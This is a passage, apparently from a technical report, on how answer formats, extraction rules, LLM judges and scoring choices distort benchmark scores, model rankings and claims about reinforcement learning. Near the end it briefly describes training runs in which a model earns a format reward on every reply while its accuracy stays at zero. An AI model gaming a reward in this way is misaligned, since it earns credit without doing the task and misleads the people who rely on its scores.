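A required format can raise a score when it prevents errors unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode often helped on classification tasks, where the model picks from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly on a medical test with 49 possible diagnoses. The researchers suggest that the format restriction kept the model from giving answers outside the list.

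A required reasoning field can also make a model reason when it would otherwise guess. When answering in free text, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed on 16 per cent of the ZebraLogic puzzles without any reasoning. A format with a reasoning field prevented this and raised its score. When Lee and colleagues excluded the guesses, most of the gain disappeared.

GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast seem to have improved on ZebraLogic because they reasoned better. Their scores mostly rose by 4 to 13 points when the prompt requested a format. The researchers read 100 of the improved answers from each model and found that most of the errors in free text had been real mistakes of logic. The structure apparently helped the models work through the clues in order. Neither model showed a comparable gain on the other two tasks.

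Asking for a format can also change answers to questions that require no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports a test with open questions such as "Name a tree". Answers became more conventional on average when the prompt asked for a data format instead of prose. The shift was clear in only six of the 44 models, and all six moved towards the most common answers. On questions with one correct answer, such a shift could raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the most common answer is right.

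### A placeholder that models took literally

A format request can fail before any reasoning begins. The CyberMetric cybersecurity test shows models the desired answer format with a placeholder where the letter should go. A person would understand a line such as "ANSWER: X" as a pattern to fill in. Four of the ten models in the audit by Berriche and colleagues did not treat CyberMetric's placeholder that way:

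- Foundation-Sec and Primus-Nemotron mostly returned empty replies.
- Gemma-4 copied the placeholder.
- Primus-Merged continued the text of the instructions.

The four models scored up to 90.9 points below comparable models, with a median gap of 81.3 points. Removing the placeholder restored valid answers for all four. The gaps may include some real differences in knowledge, but an empty reply or a copied placeholder is not evidence of what a model knows.

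A more lenient extractor would not have helped, because the replies contained no answer. An evaluator could find the fault by reading a few outputs from each model and avoid it by showing a complete example with a real letter.

### Asking for a format in a reasoning test

The safest procedure is to let the model answer in free text and convert the answer to the required format in a second call. The evaluator should keep the first reply, because the conversion can introduce errors or improve an unclear answer. The second call also adds time and tokens, though it is usually short.

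If a test must use a single call, the best choice is a small format that puts the reasoning first and the answer last. The token limit must leave room for the extra field names and repeated text. No format is safe for every model. Lee and colleagues found no consistent ranking among the four formats they tested, and *Lost in Formatting* (2026) reached the same conclusion after more than 280 experiments on extracting information from text.

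Testing a model on the same sample of questions in free text and in the chosen format shows whether the format lowers that model's accuracy. The sample should include difficult questions, since a model that does well in JSON on GSM8K may still lose points on harder mathematics.

Sometimes the format is part of the task. A model that controls other software has to produce valid JSON while solving the problem, so an evaluator who wants to predict its performance there should test it under the same conditions. The lower score then fairly measures performance in that use, but not how well the model can reason without a required format.

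## Extracting the answer from finished text

Software has to find the model's answer in the finished text, however the evaluator asks for it. An extraction rule can miss a correct answer, which lowers the score. It can also produce a false match by picking out a number or letter that agrees with the reference answer when the model's actual answer was wrong.

### Six replies to the notebook problem

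The simplest extractors for numerical answers take either the number directly after a fixed marker, here "the answer is", or the last number in the reply. Other extractors try several such rules in order and stop at the first one that finds something. The list used here tries `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that many models put around a final answer, then "the answer is" with or without a currency sign, and then the last number.

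The table applies these rules to six possible endings of a reply to the notebook problem, whose reference answer is 12.5. The first five endings are correct. In the sixth, the model wrongly treats the pen as free.

| End of the reply | Fixed marker | Last number | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The answer is $12.50 | none | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| The total is `\boxed{12.50}` | none | 12.50 | 12.50 |
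| The answer is 12.50. Check: 12.50 − 1.50 = 11.00 | 12.50 | 11.00 | 12.50 |
| For the notebooks, the answer is 11.00. With the pen, it is 12.50 | 11.00 | 12.50 | 11.00 |
| The answer is 11.00. If the pen were not free, it would be 12.50 | 11.00 | 12.50 | 11.00 |

The marker rule misses three correct answers because of a dollar sign, a box and a subtotal. The last-number rule misses the answer that the model checked afterwards, and it gives a point to the sixth reply, which is wrong. The ordered list makes only one error, on the fifth reply.

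No rule based on position can grade both of the last two replies correctly. Each has 11.00 after "the answer is" and 12.50 at the end, but only one reply is right. The grader has to understand the sentences to tell them apart.

### Three scores for one set of outputs

Verma measured how much the choice of rule matters on real outputs. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, with a limit of 512 tokens, and three rules then graded the same stored text:

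| Rule | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| loose patterns | 720 | 54.59% |

The loose rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, and took the last number if it found none of them. It can therefore differ from the last-number rule only where a pattern matched. In at least 472 replies (1,192 − 720), a pattern must have picked a wrong number when the last number was right. Verma found that the patterns had often matched intermediate arithmetic. Adding patterns to an extractor can lower its accuracy if they are tried before a rule that works.

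The last-number rule did best here because some replies gave their final value somewhere other than directly after the marker. Verma warns against treating this as a general result, and a model that often checks its work would probably do worse under that rule. Even 90.37 per cent may be slightly too low, since the same model scored 1.67 points higher with the same token limit in Verma's sweep. The two runs may have differed in other ways, though.

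The 36-point spread is even wider than the 26 points in Kurt's re-scoring of the Last Letter outputs.

### Letters in multiple-choice replies

A single letter seems easier to find than a number, but letters also occur in ordinary sentences. RedSage-Bench, the cybersecurity test with the faulty newline stop, grades each reply in three ways. Exact match requires the reply to be the right letter and nothing else, prefix match requires it to begin with the right letter, and a pattern search looks for a letter in the text. The benchmark doesn't say which result is the official score. Berriche and colleagues applied all three to identical outputs:

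| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged often wrote the correct letter and then continued in prose, so it scored 0.3 per cent under exact match and 80.0 per cent under a looser rule. RedSage-Qwen3, a model from the benchmark's own developers, also scored only 10.8 per cent under exact match. Exact match mostly measures whether a model can reply with a bare letter, and the auditors found that none of their eight benchmarks is meant to test that.

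Prefix match has the opposite weakness. In its simplest form, it would accept a reply that begins with "Because" as the letter B.

#### The first letter of an explanation

On SECURE, another benchmark in the audit, the extractor took the first option letter in the reply. The correct answer to one question, about the incident in which attackers used a rogue master to control emergency systems, was B. Primus-Merged began its reply by repeating the list of options, so the extractor recorded A.

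On the part of SECURE that contains this question, 950 of the model's 1,072 replies were explanations or repeated lists, and it scored 48 points below comparable models. SECURE had no published extractor, so Berriche and colleagues reconstructed one. A different reconstruction might have lowered the score less. With a new prompt and a language model as grader, the score on this part rose from 11.4 to 78.5 per cent. The new prompt produced new replies, so replacing the extractor can't account for the whole gain.

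#### An ordered list for letters

The auditors also print an ordered list for multiple-choice replies, which they used only for comparison. At each step, the program searches from the last line upwards:

1. It looks for a letter from A to D after "Answer:" or "Final Answer:".
2. It looks for a line that consists of one such letter.
3. It looks for a line that starts with one of these letters, unless a closing bracket follows.
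4. It looks for any of these letters standing alone, in upper or lower case.

The first two steps are fairly safe, but the other two can fail on ordinary English. Suppose the notebook problem has the options A) 11.00, B) 12.50, C) 13.50 and D) 15.00, and a model replies with one of the following sentences, all of which point to B.

| Reply | Letter returned | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the pen gives 12.50. | A | the line starts with A |
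| Four notebooks and a pen cost 12.50. | A | the article "a" stands alone |
| I'd pick the second option. | D | the apostrophe separates the d |

The later steps reduce the number of unreadable answers, but partly by replacing them with guesses.

### Extractors that look in the wrong place

In CTI-Bench, a test of threat analysis, models rate software vulnerabilities by writing a CVSS vector, a standard string that encodes how an attack works and how much harm it does. The prompt requires the vector to be on the last line, but the released extractor takes the last vector in the reply, whatever line it is on.

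Berriche and colleagues compared this extractor with one that reads only the last line, as the prompt implies. The two disagreed on 30.4 per cent of the 7,142 replies in which at least one of them found a vector. The disagreement rate was zero for GPT-5.4 and 0.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed the instruction. It was 52.8 per cent for Qwen3.6 and 96.5 per cent for Primus-Merged.

In one reply, Primus-Merged wrote "The final answer is:" and the correct vector, then continued with unrelated text about a course unit. The released extractor found the vector, while the last-line rule found nothing. The extractor, which is more lenient, is fairer here because the model had clearly stated its answer. But it would also accept a vector that a model mentioned and then rejected, if no other vector followed.

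A last-line rule can cause more trouble when the prompt calls for step-by-step reasoning. AthenaBench, a related benchmark, tests whether a model can identify the attack techniques described in a text, and grades only the last line of the response. A model may name the right techniques in its reasoning but leave them out of that line. When the auditors compared prompts with no examples, four examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning, scores differed by a median of 7 points and by up to 40 points for one model. Some of the difference may come from better or worse reasoning, because each prompt produced new text, so the auditors classify it as prompt sensitivity rather than an extraction fault.

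### Decimal points and digits in other languages

The same number can look different in another language. MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined a widely used extractor for it from Kaggle, a data-science website. The extractor works as follows:

1. It discards everything before the word that introduces the answer, such as "Answer" in English.
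2. It deletes all commas.
3. It takes the last number in what remains, and reads a full stop as a decimal point.
4. It removes any zeros at the end of the decimals.

These steps suit English, in which commas separate thousands. Many other languages use the comma for decimals and a point or a space for thousands:

| Written answer | Intended value | Extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (English) | 2000 | 2000 |
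| 2.000 | 2000 | 2 |
| 2 000 | 2000 | 000 |
| 12,50 | 12.5 | 1250 |

Peter and colleagues wrote a more flexible extractor. It takes the last number in the whole reply, treats two zeros after a comma or point as cents and drops them, and converts Bengali digits to the digits used in English. The table shows its effect on the original questions.

| Model and language | Kaggle extractor | New extractor |
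|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, French | 82.4% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, French | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% |

GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in mathematics in French than in English, but the extractor caused more than half of that gap. Mistranslated and ambiguous questions explained most of the rest. Gemma 3 gained 41 points in Bengali with the new extractor, mainly because it wrote its answers in Bengali digits, which the old extractor never matched with the reference. The new extractor also works without the introductory word, so number formats may not account for every gain.

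The new rule relies on every answer in GSM8K being a whole number. If a test also included decimal answers, the extractor would have to account for the language of the reply, since "12.500" means twelve and a half in English and twelve thousand five hundred in German. Peter and colleagues advise revising the rule before using it on other tasks.

### Checking whether two expressions are equal

In harder math problems, the answer may be a fraction, a formula, an interval or a matrix. An evaluator can use a symbolic equivalence checker, which converts the extracted answer and the reference answer into mathematical objects and tests whether they are equal. The checker would accept 12.5, 12.50 and 25/2 as answers to the notebook problem, whereas a last-number rule would read 25/2 as 2.

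The Open LLM Leaderboard had used such a checker for MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult competition problems, but it worked badly. Models had to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." All six notebook replies in the first table would have been unreadable under this rule. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists errors at three stages:

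| Stage | Example | Old result |
|---|---|---|
| finding the answer | he has `\boxed{5}` cars | nothing found |
| converting it | 100% | nothing found |
| converting it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 |
| comparing it | 0.333333 with 1/3 | not equal |
| comparing it | k = 1 with 1 | not equal |

The third example could have caused false matches as well as misses. If the old software also reduced the reference answer to 0, it would have accepted any other equation ending in "= 0".

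Hugging Face replaced the old evaluator with its own tool, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. On average, a model got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points. The gains were largest in algebra, at 8.27 points, and prealgebra, at 6.93, probably because those answers are often sets or matrices. A few models gained almost 90 points on these two subjects. The scores of DeepSeek's models nearly tripled because they usually put their answers in boxes, which the old evaluator could not read.

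These figures show the net effect of the change. Hugging Face doesn't report how many of the newly accepted answers were false matches. One example lists the new tool's result for a boxed 41 as 4, which is either a misprint or a remaining error.

Checking for mathematical equality can also accept wrong answers. If the task is to factor x² − 1, a reply that repeats x² − 1 is equal to the reference answer, (x − 1)(x + 1), but doesn't answer the question.

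### Answers not found and answers wrongly rejected

A model can score low because the extraction software found no answer or because it found a correct answer and rejected it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured these two errors separately for 36 models on 15 tasks. The prompt asked every model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. The study used text patterns to find this line and Math-Verify to compare the mathematical answers.

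Nemotron-Super, a large language model, judged which replies were actually correct. Eleven people also labelled a random sample, making 3,212 annotations in total, and agreed with the model 97.5 per cent of the time. The table shows how many points some of the models lost when scored with the patterns on five mathematics tests, including GSM8K and AIME.

| Model | Total loss | Answer not found | Answer found but rejected |
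|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 10.8 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 15.2 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 10.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |

The patterns found no answer in over 60 per cent of Llama-3 70B's mathematics replies and in around 20 per cent of Qwen-3 32B's. Larger models usually followed the format better, but the largest Llama model did far worse than the 8B model. Anyone using the patterns to compare these two models would have underestimated the larger one's advantage by 25 points.

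Llama-3 70B lost 29 points because more than 60 per cent of its replies were unreadable, so over half of those replies were probably wrong anyway. The limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut some of them off.

For Gemma-3 27B, nearly all of the loss came from answers that the software found but then rejected. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many such rejections to wordy answers that follow the format but do not match the reference. Answers are also rejected after being found in multiple-choice tests, where Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points, all but half a point of them in this way.

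### A second language model as reader

Like a human reader, a second language model can recognize that only one of the fifth and sixth notebook replies gives 12.50 as the total. Some evaluators have the model copy out the answer, then use ordinary software to compare it with the reference answer. Others give the model the question, the reply and the reference answer, and ask whether the reply is correct. A model used this second way is usually called a judge.

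*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a paper on a multilingual European model, uses judges because rule-based extraction is unreliable for models that sometimes format their outputs incorrectly. The judges' verdicts correlated substantially better with human grading than the results of rule-based extraction did. Each answer's score was the average of three large models' verdicts, so an answer that two of them accepted would presumably earn two thirds of a point.

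A higher correlation doesn't show how often a judge is wrong. The table gives more detailed figures from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, showing how often each grader agreed with the reference labels, in per cent.

| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| patterns and Math-Verify | 94.4 | 73.3 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 71.2 | 58.7 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 99.0 | 93.6 | 90.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |
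| BERT-as-a-Judge | 98.8 | 93.7 | 89.8 |

The smallest judge was much less accurate than the patterns, so using a model does not always improve accuracy. The judges' accuracy stopped rising with size at around 10 billion parameters, and letting them reason before their verdict did not help. BERT-as-a-Judge, a classifier with 210 million parameters trained on about a million labelled replies, did about as well as judges more than 50 times its size.

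Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, because the labels come from a model that people disagreed with 2.5 per cent of the time. The EuroLLM comparison is not fully independent support, because the two teams share several institutions and one of the three EuroLLM judges belongs to the same Nemotron family as the model that supplied the labels.

#### Repairing, solving and choosing

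A language model can make errors that a pattern cannot, because it is able to do the task that it is grading. The notebook problem shows three ways this can happen:

- The model repairs a wrong answer. The reply says "11.00 + 1.50 = 13.50. The answer is 13.50", and the reader corrects the sum and records 12.50.
- The model solves the problem itself. The reply breaks off at "Total: 11.00 + 1.50", and the reader completes the addition.
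- The model chooses among several answers. The reply says "It is either 11.00 or 12.50", and a judge that has the reference accepts the reply because one of the two matches.

All three raise the score by turning wrong or missing answers into correct ones. They help weak models most, because those models make more slips and leave more replies unfinished.

Berriche and colleagues wrote their judge's instructions to prevent this. The judge, GPT-5.4, had to copy the answer word for word, without correcting, inferring or improving anything, before giving a verdict. It had to ignore letters that appeared only in explanations and, if a reply contained inconsistent answers, take the most prominent or final one.

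In one case, Llama-3.3 had to name the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. It mentioned the correct category, CWE-79, near the start, then proposed and rejected others in a loop without settling on one. The judge marked the response as unanswered. A rule that accepted the correct category anywhere in the text would have marked it correct.

#### Measured error rates

The audit's judge agreed with human checkers on all 80 replies in a random sample. Most replies are easy to read, so the auditors also drew 120 difficult ones, half from replies in which the judge had found no answer and half from multiple-choice replies on which it disagreed with a pattern-based extractor. Two people labelled them, and the judge was right on 113, or 94.2 per cent. Its seven errors included crediting answers that the model had never settled on and missing answers that it had. Berriche and colleagues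 don't say how many errors were of each kind, so readers can't calculate separate rates for repaired and invented answers.

The judge and the patterns gave different verdicts on about 12 per cent of the multiple-choice replies. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the first on 98.1 per cent of these, which suggests that the patterns were usually wrong. The two judges agreed on 99.6 per cent of all 437,508 replies that both graded. But two judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a human check. GPT-5.4, the first judge, was also one of the models tested, and it scored only 0.22 points higher when it graded itself than when Sonnet graded it.

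*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with the same companies' APIs. To extract multiple-choice and numerical answers, the researchers applied an ordered list of patterns and used GPT-4o-mini only when the patterns failed. Across the whole study, they obtained an answer from 99.9 per cent of replies. People checked 1,280 replies and agreed with the result for 98.7 per cent of them.

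The software had marked all 1,280 of those replies as wrong or unreadable. The check is therefore good evidence that the software missed few correct answers. It could not detect false matches or answers that GPT-4o-mini had repaired, because those counted as correct.

Using a model only as a fallback takes little compute, but it leaves many errors in place because the model is not run on replies where a pattern extracted the wrong text or the comparison failed. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used their classifier only on replies in which the patterns found nothing, accuracy on mathematics rose from 87.3 to 89.9 per cent. Using the classifier on every reply gave 93.9 per cent.

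#### Withholding the question or the reference

An evaluator can also withhold the question from the reading model, which makes the model less able to solve it. Withholding the reference answer as well prevents the model from picking the matching answer when the text contains several.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a second version of their classifier on only the reply and the reference, without the question. Its accuracy stayed at 93.9 per cent on mathematics, fell from 97.7 to 97.3 per cent on multiple-choice tests, and fell by 5 points on tests where the answer comes from a passage. On passage-based tests, the grader often needs the question to see whether a differently worded answer fits. They didn't test whether withholding the question reduced repairs, and a reader might still correct a reply such as "11.00 + 1.50 = 13.50" without seeing the question.

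For a numerical reasoning test, the evaluator can give the extracting model only the reply, without the question or the reference answer. The model copies out the final answer or reports that there is none, and a symbolic checker compares the result with the reference. Software can then confirm that the copied answer appears in the reply. This check would catch the model changing 13.50 to 12.50, because 12.50 appears nowhere in the reply, and it would catch the completed addition for the same reason. It would not catch the model picking one of two stated answers, but without the reference the model cannot determine which one would be marked correct.

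## Effects on model rankings and on claims about training

Most people use benchmark scores to compare models. An error that lowers every score equally may not matter to them, but many artefacts depend on how a model writes, so they can put models in the wrong order. They can also make a training method seem to improve reasoning when it has mainly changed where the model writes its answer.

### When an artefact cancels

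Suppose a model would score a with a faultless pipeline, and an artefact costs it d points. The measured lead of model 1 over model 2 is then

(a₁ − d₁) − (a₂ − d₂) = (a₁ − a₂) − (d₁ − d₂)

If both models lose the same number of points, d₁ − d₂ is zero and the measured lead is correct, although both scores are too low. If model 1 is better, the order reverses only when its extra loss, d₁ − d₂, is larger than its true lead. For example, if its true lead is two points, an extra loss of one point leaves it one point ahead, while an extra loss of three puts it one point behind.

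Some artefacts instead remove the same share, h, of every model's correct answers. The full stop used as a stop sequence in DROP cut off every decimal answer, so each model lost credit for the decimal questions it would have got right. A true score of a becomes (1 − h) × a. With h = 0.2, scores of 90 and 80 become 72 and 64, so the order stays the same but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

Neither kind of cancellation works when the drop in score depends on the model's response style. A newline stop sequence ruins the score of a model that opens a reasoning block but doesn't affect the score of one that replies with only a letter.

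### The frozen-settings defence

Hugging Face already knew that a colon was cutting off GSM8K solutions on its leaderboard when ArkaAbacus reported the problem. The maintainers replied that they had frozen a year-old version of the software so that every model faced "exactly the same setup". In their experience, that version helped on some tasks and hurt on others, "so the overall ranking should be fair". They gave a similar answer when DavidGF, in *GSM8K*, asked why SauerkrautLM-Qwen-32b scored much lower with the leaderboard's version than with a newer one. They wrote that the setup was strictly comparable, though perhaps not the best possible.

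Part of this defence is sound. If the leaderboard had changed its settings halfway, old and new scores would no longer have been comparable, and rerunning all the old models takes a lot of computing time.

But identical settings rank models fairly only if they lower the models' scores by about the same amount. Removing the colon raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct by 5.1 points and Smaug by 21.1. Llama had therefore lost about 6 per cent of its correct answers to the fault, and Smaug about 24 per cent. For the overall ranking of these two models to be fair, the settings on the other tests would have to raise Smaug's scores by a total of 16 points relative to Llama's. There is no obvious reason why they would, since a multiple-choice test that compares probabilities, for example, does not score long solutions.

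Averaging scores across tests reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In an average of six tests, the colon would lower Smaug's score by 3.5 points and Llama's by 0.9, and a difference of 2.6 or 2.7 points can move a model many places in a ranking where scores are close together.

A leaderboard can fix a known fault and still keep its scores comparable. When Hugging Face replaced the grader for MATH-Hard, it re-evaluated all 3,751 models so that they were still tested under the same setup.

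### Ranks under a common pipeline

In their cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues ranked ten models on each benchmark under its original settings and again under a common pipeline. They compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the number of places a model moved. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

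| Benchmark | ρ | Largest rise, in places | Largest fall, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | −0.47 | Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6, 6 | Primus-Nemotron, 7 |
| SecEval | 0.03 | Gemma-4, 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.3 and Foundation-Sec, 5 |
| AthenaBench | 0.42 | Gemma-4, 7 | GPT-OSS, 5 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | Gemma-4, 6 | Foundation-Sec, 4 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | Gemma-4 and two others, 3 | GPT-OSS, 5 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | Gemma-4 and Primus-Nemotron, 4 | Foundation-Sec, 4 |
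| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | Gemma-4, 5 | Primus-Merged, 3 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | Gemma-4, 5 | RedSage-Qwen3, 3 |

Nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. When the auditors resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7 per cent of the samples, so the choice of questions does not explain these shifts.

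The count of nine probably overstates how many models the original settings had measured badly. A model can fall in rank because others pass it, even if its own score stays the same. Five models rose on MMLU-CS, so such a model could have dropped up to five places there. Gemma-4 is a clearer case because it rose on all eight benchmarks, which suggests that the original settings had repeatedly put it at a disadvantage.

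Under the common pipeline, all four models specialised in cybersecurity fell three to seven places on MMLU-CS. Someone who chose a specialised model from the original ranking might have chosen differently from the new one. But the common pipeline is only one reasonable set of choices. It changed prompts, decoding and token limits together and produced new replies, so the shifts can't be traced to a single setting.

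Two benchmarks can also rank models differently on nearly the same task. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test whether models can rate vulnerabilities and name attackers, but their scoring rules differ. Berriche and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.29 for rating vulnerabilities and 0.24 for naming attackers, so only about 62 to 65 per cent of the pairs were in the same order on both benchmarks.

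### One set of answers, three rankings

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, changed only the scoring rule. The study covers 12 models and 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. Some questions ask which rule applies, others require arithmetic with figures from the text. Pall graded the same answers in three ways:

- String matching compared each answer with the reference through a series of text and number rules.
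- A judge, the small model phi4-mini, gave its own verdict on the answers, except for yes-or-no questions.
- A combined rule accepted an answer if either string matching or the judge accepted it.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ranked last under string matching (75.1 per cent), seventh under the judge (92.4 per cent) and joint first under the combined rule (98.0 per cent). On the questions it reviewed, the judge accepted 93 of the 99 answers that string matching had rejected.

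The first-place ranking is weak evidence of ability because the combined rule counts an answer as correct if either string matching or the judge accepts it. The rule can therefore only raise a string-matching score, and it helps most where string matching rejected many answers. The seventh-place ranking is the fairer comparison because there the judge could also reject answers.

Even without the combined rule, the rankings from string matching and from the judge had little in common. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from tenth to first. The correlation between the two methods was −0.27, but with only 12 models this is compatible with no relation (p = 0.39).

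The judge's ranking is uncertain too. The judge, phi4-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters and agreed with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on only 79.9 per cent of the 874 answers both graded. Its scores for the 12 models span just 7.6 points, so a modest number of wrong verdicts could change the order. Under string matching, the models were either all right or all wrong on 148 of the 406 questions, so only the other 258 affect the ranking.

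The cause of DeepSeek's low score remains unknown. Pall tested whether wordy answers were to blame and found that answer length did not predict which rejected answers the judge would accept, after controlling for task and model. When Pall reran 11 of the models with the same 512-token limit, DeepSeek gained 10.6 points under string matching, while the others moved by at most 4.2. That gain would have lifted DeepSeek from last to second without any judge if the other scores had stayed the same. The provider and logging had also changed for some models, so the token limit may not explain the gain.

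### A better extractor that barely changed the order

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) reports a case in which rankings held despite a large extraction fault. The paper introduced BenchHub, a collection of existing benchmarks sorted by subject and skill, and used it to compare 15 models in English and Korean. The prompts asked for the final answer in a box. The software could not extract an answer from 98.0 per cent of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies, compared with 13.3 per cent of its English ones.

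The BenchHub team added rules for common Korean answer phrases and re-scored every stored reply. Gemma-3-4B's failure rate fell to 1.1 per cent, and Olmo-3-7B's fell from 66.8 to 14.8 per cent. Yet the old and new model rankings correlated at 0.99 overall and at least 0.98 in every category.

A rank correlation can be 0.99 even when one score has been corrected by a large amount. If one of 15 models climbs two places and the two it passes each drop one, Σd² is 6 and ρ is 0.99. Because ρ depends only on the order, it is the same whether the model gained 2 points or 30. The researchers say that most of the small remaining difference came from correcting Gemma-3-4B's rank.

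The fault also seriously affected only a few models. Most of the others put over 90 per cent of their answers in boxes, which the old extractor could already read. The team then read 160 of the remaining failures and found a valid answer in only two, so a better extractor would probably have changed little else. However, another table in the paper still lists 43.4 per cent of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies as unread, which does not fit the 1.1 per cent.

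The BenchHub result and the cybersecurity audit are consistent, because re-scoring in BenchHub corrected one stage for a few models, while the audit changed several stages for all of them. Evaluators can't assume that a fault has left a ranking unchanged, but they can check with little effort if the fault is in the extractor and they have stored the replies.

### Why training claims are especially exposed

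A study of a training method usually compares a model before and after training. The two versions may have much the same mathematical ability but write very differently, because training changes the format of answers as well as their content. Scoring errors caused by the test's output format or stop sequences are therefore unlikely to cancel out when the two versions are compared.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) almost unavoidably teaches a model the answer format its grader expects. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program extracts and checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Because the program rewards a correct answer only if it can extract it, the model learns to put answers in the expected place. It can also learn to stop after the answer. If the test uses a similar extractor, the score rises even when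 the reasoning is no better.

Sometimes a model learns only the format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reward-based training, describes runs that give a small reward for the right format and a larger one for the right answer. The total reward can rise as the model learns to earn the format reward on every reply, even if its accuracy stays at zero.

### Gains that shrank under a common evaluation

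In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models under the same conditions, with suitable chat templates, high token limits and an extractor that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. They averaged ten runs on the small competition tests and three on the others. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

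| Trained model | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Open-RS3 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 28.7 | 29.7 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 64.3 | 76.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 64.3 | 79.4 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

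The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. They confirmed DeepScaleR's gains, and found that models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500.

Format is only one possible reason the gains disappeared. AIME 2024 is so small that scores from single runs can differ by many points by chance, so a method that seemed to work in one run may not have improved the model. The same model's average also varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

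### Baselines that were too low

In a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the untrained models' scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with the developers' official figures or those from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Prabhu also worked on the Hochlehnert study, so the two are not fully independent. Most of the papers reported such low scores for the untrained model that the size of the improvement was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the official or Hochlehnert figure for the untrained one. Likely causes of these discrepancies included answer format, answer extraction, sampling settings and token limits.

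One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. It put the model's baseline at 49.4 per cent, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 per cent. The table subtracts each baseline from the scores after training.

| What earned the reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
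|---|---|---|---|
| writing an answer box | 65.8% | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| chance | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| a wrong answer | 74.0% | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| a right answer | 78.2% | 28.8 | 13.9 |

*Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, made the same adjustment in round numbers. After the adjustment, the reward for right answers keeps about half of its apparent benefit. The reward for boxing answers loses nearly all of its benefit, as one would expect if that reward had mainly taught the model to present answers readably.

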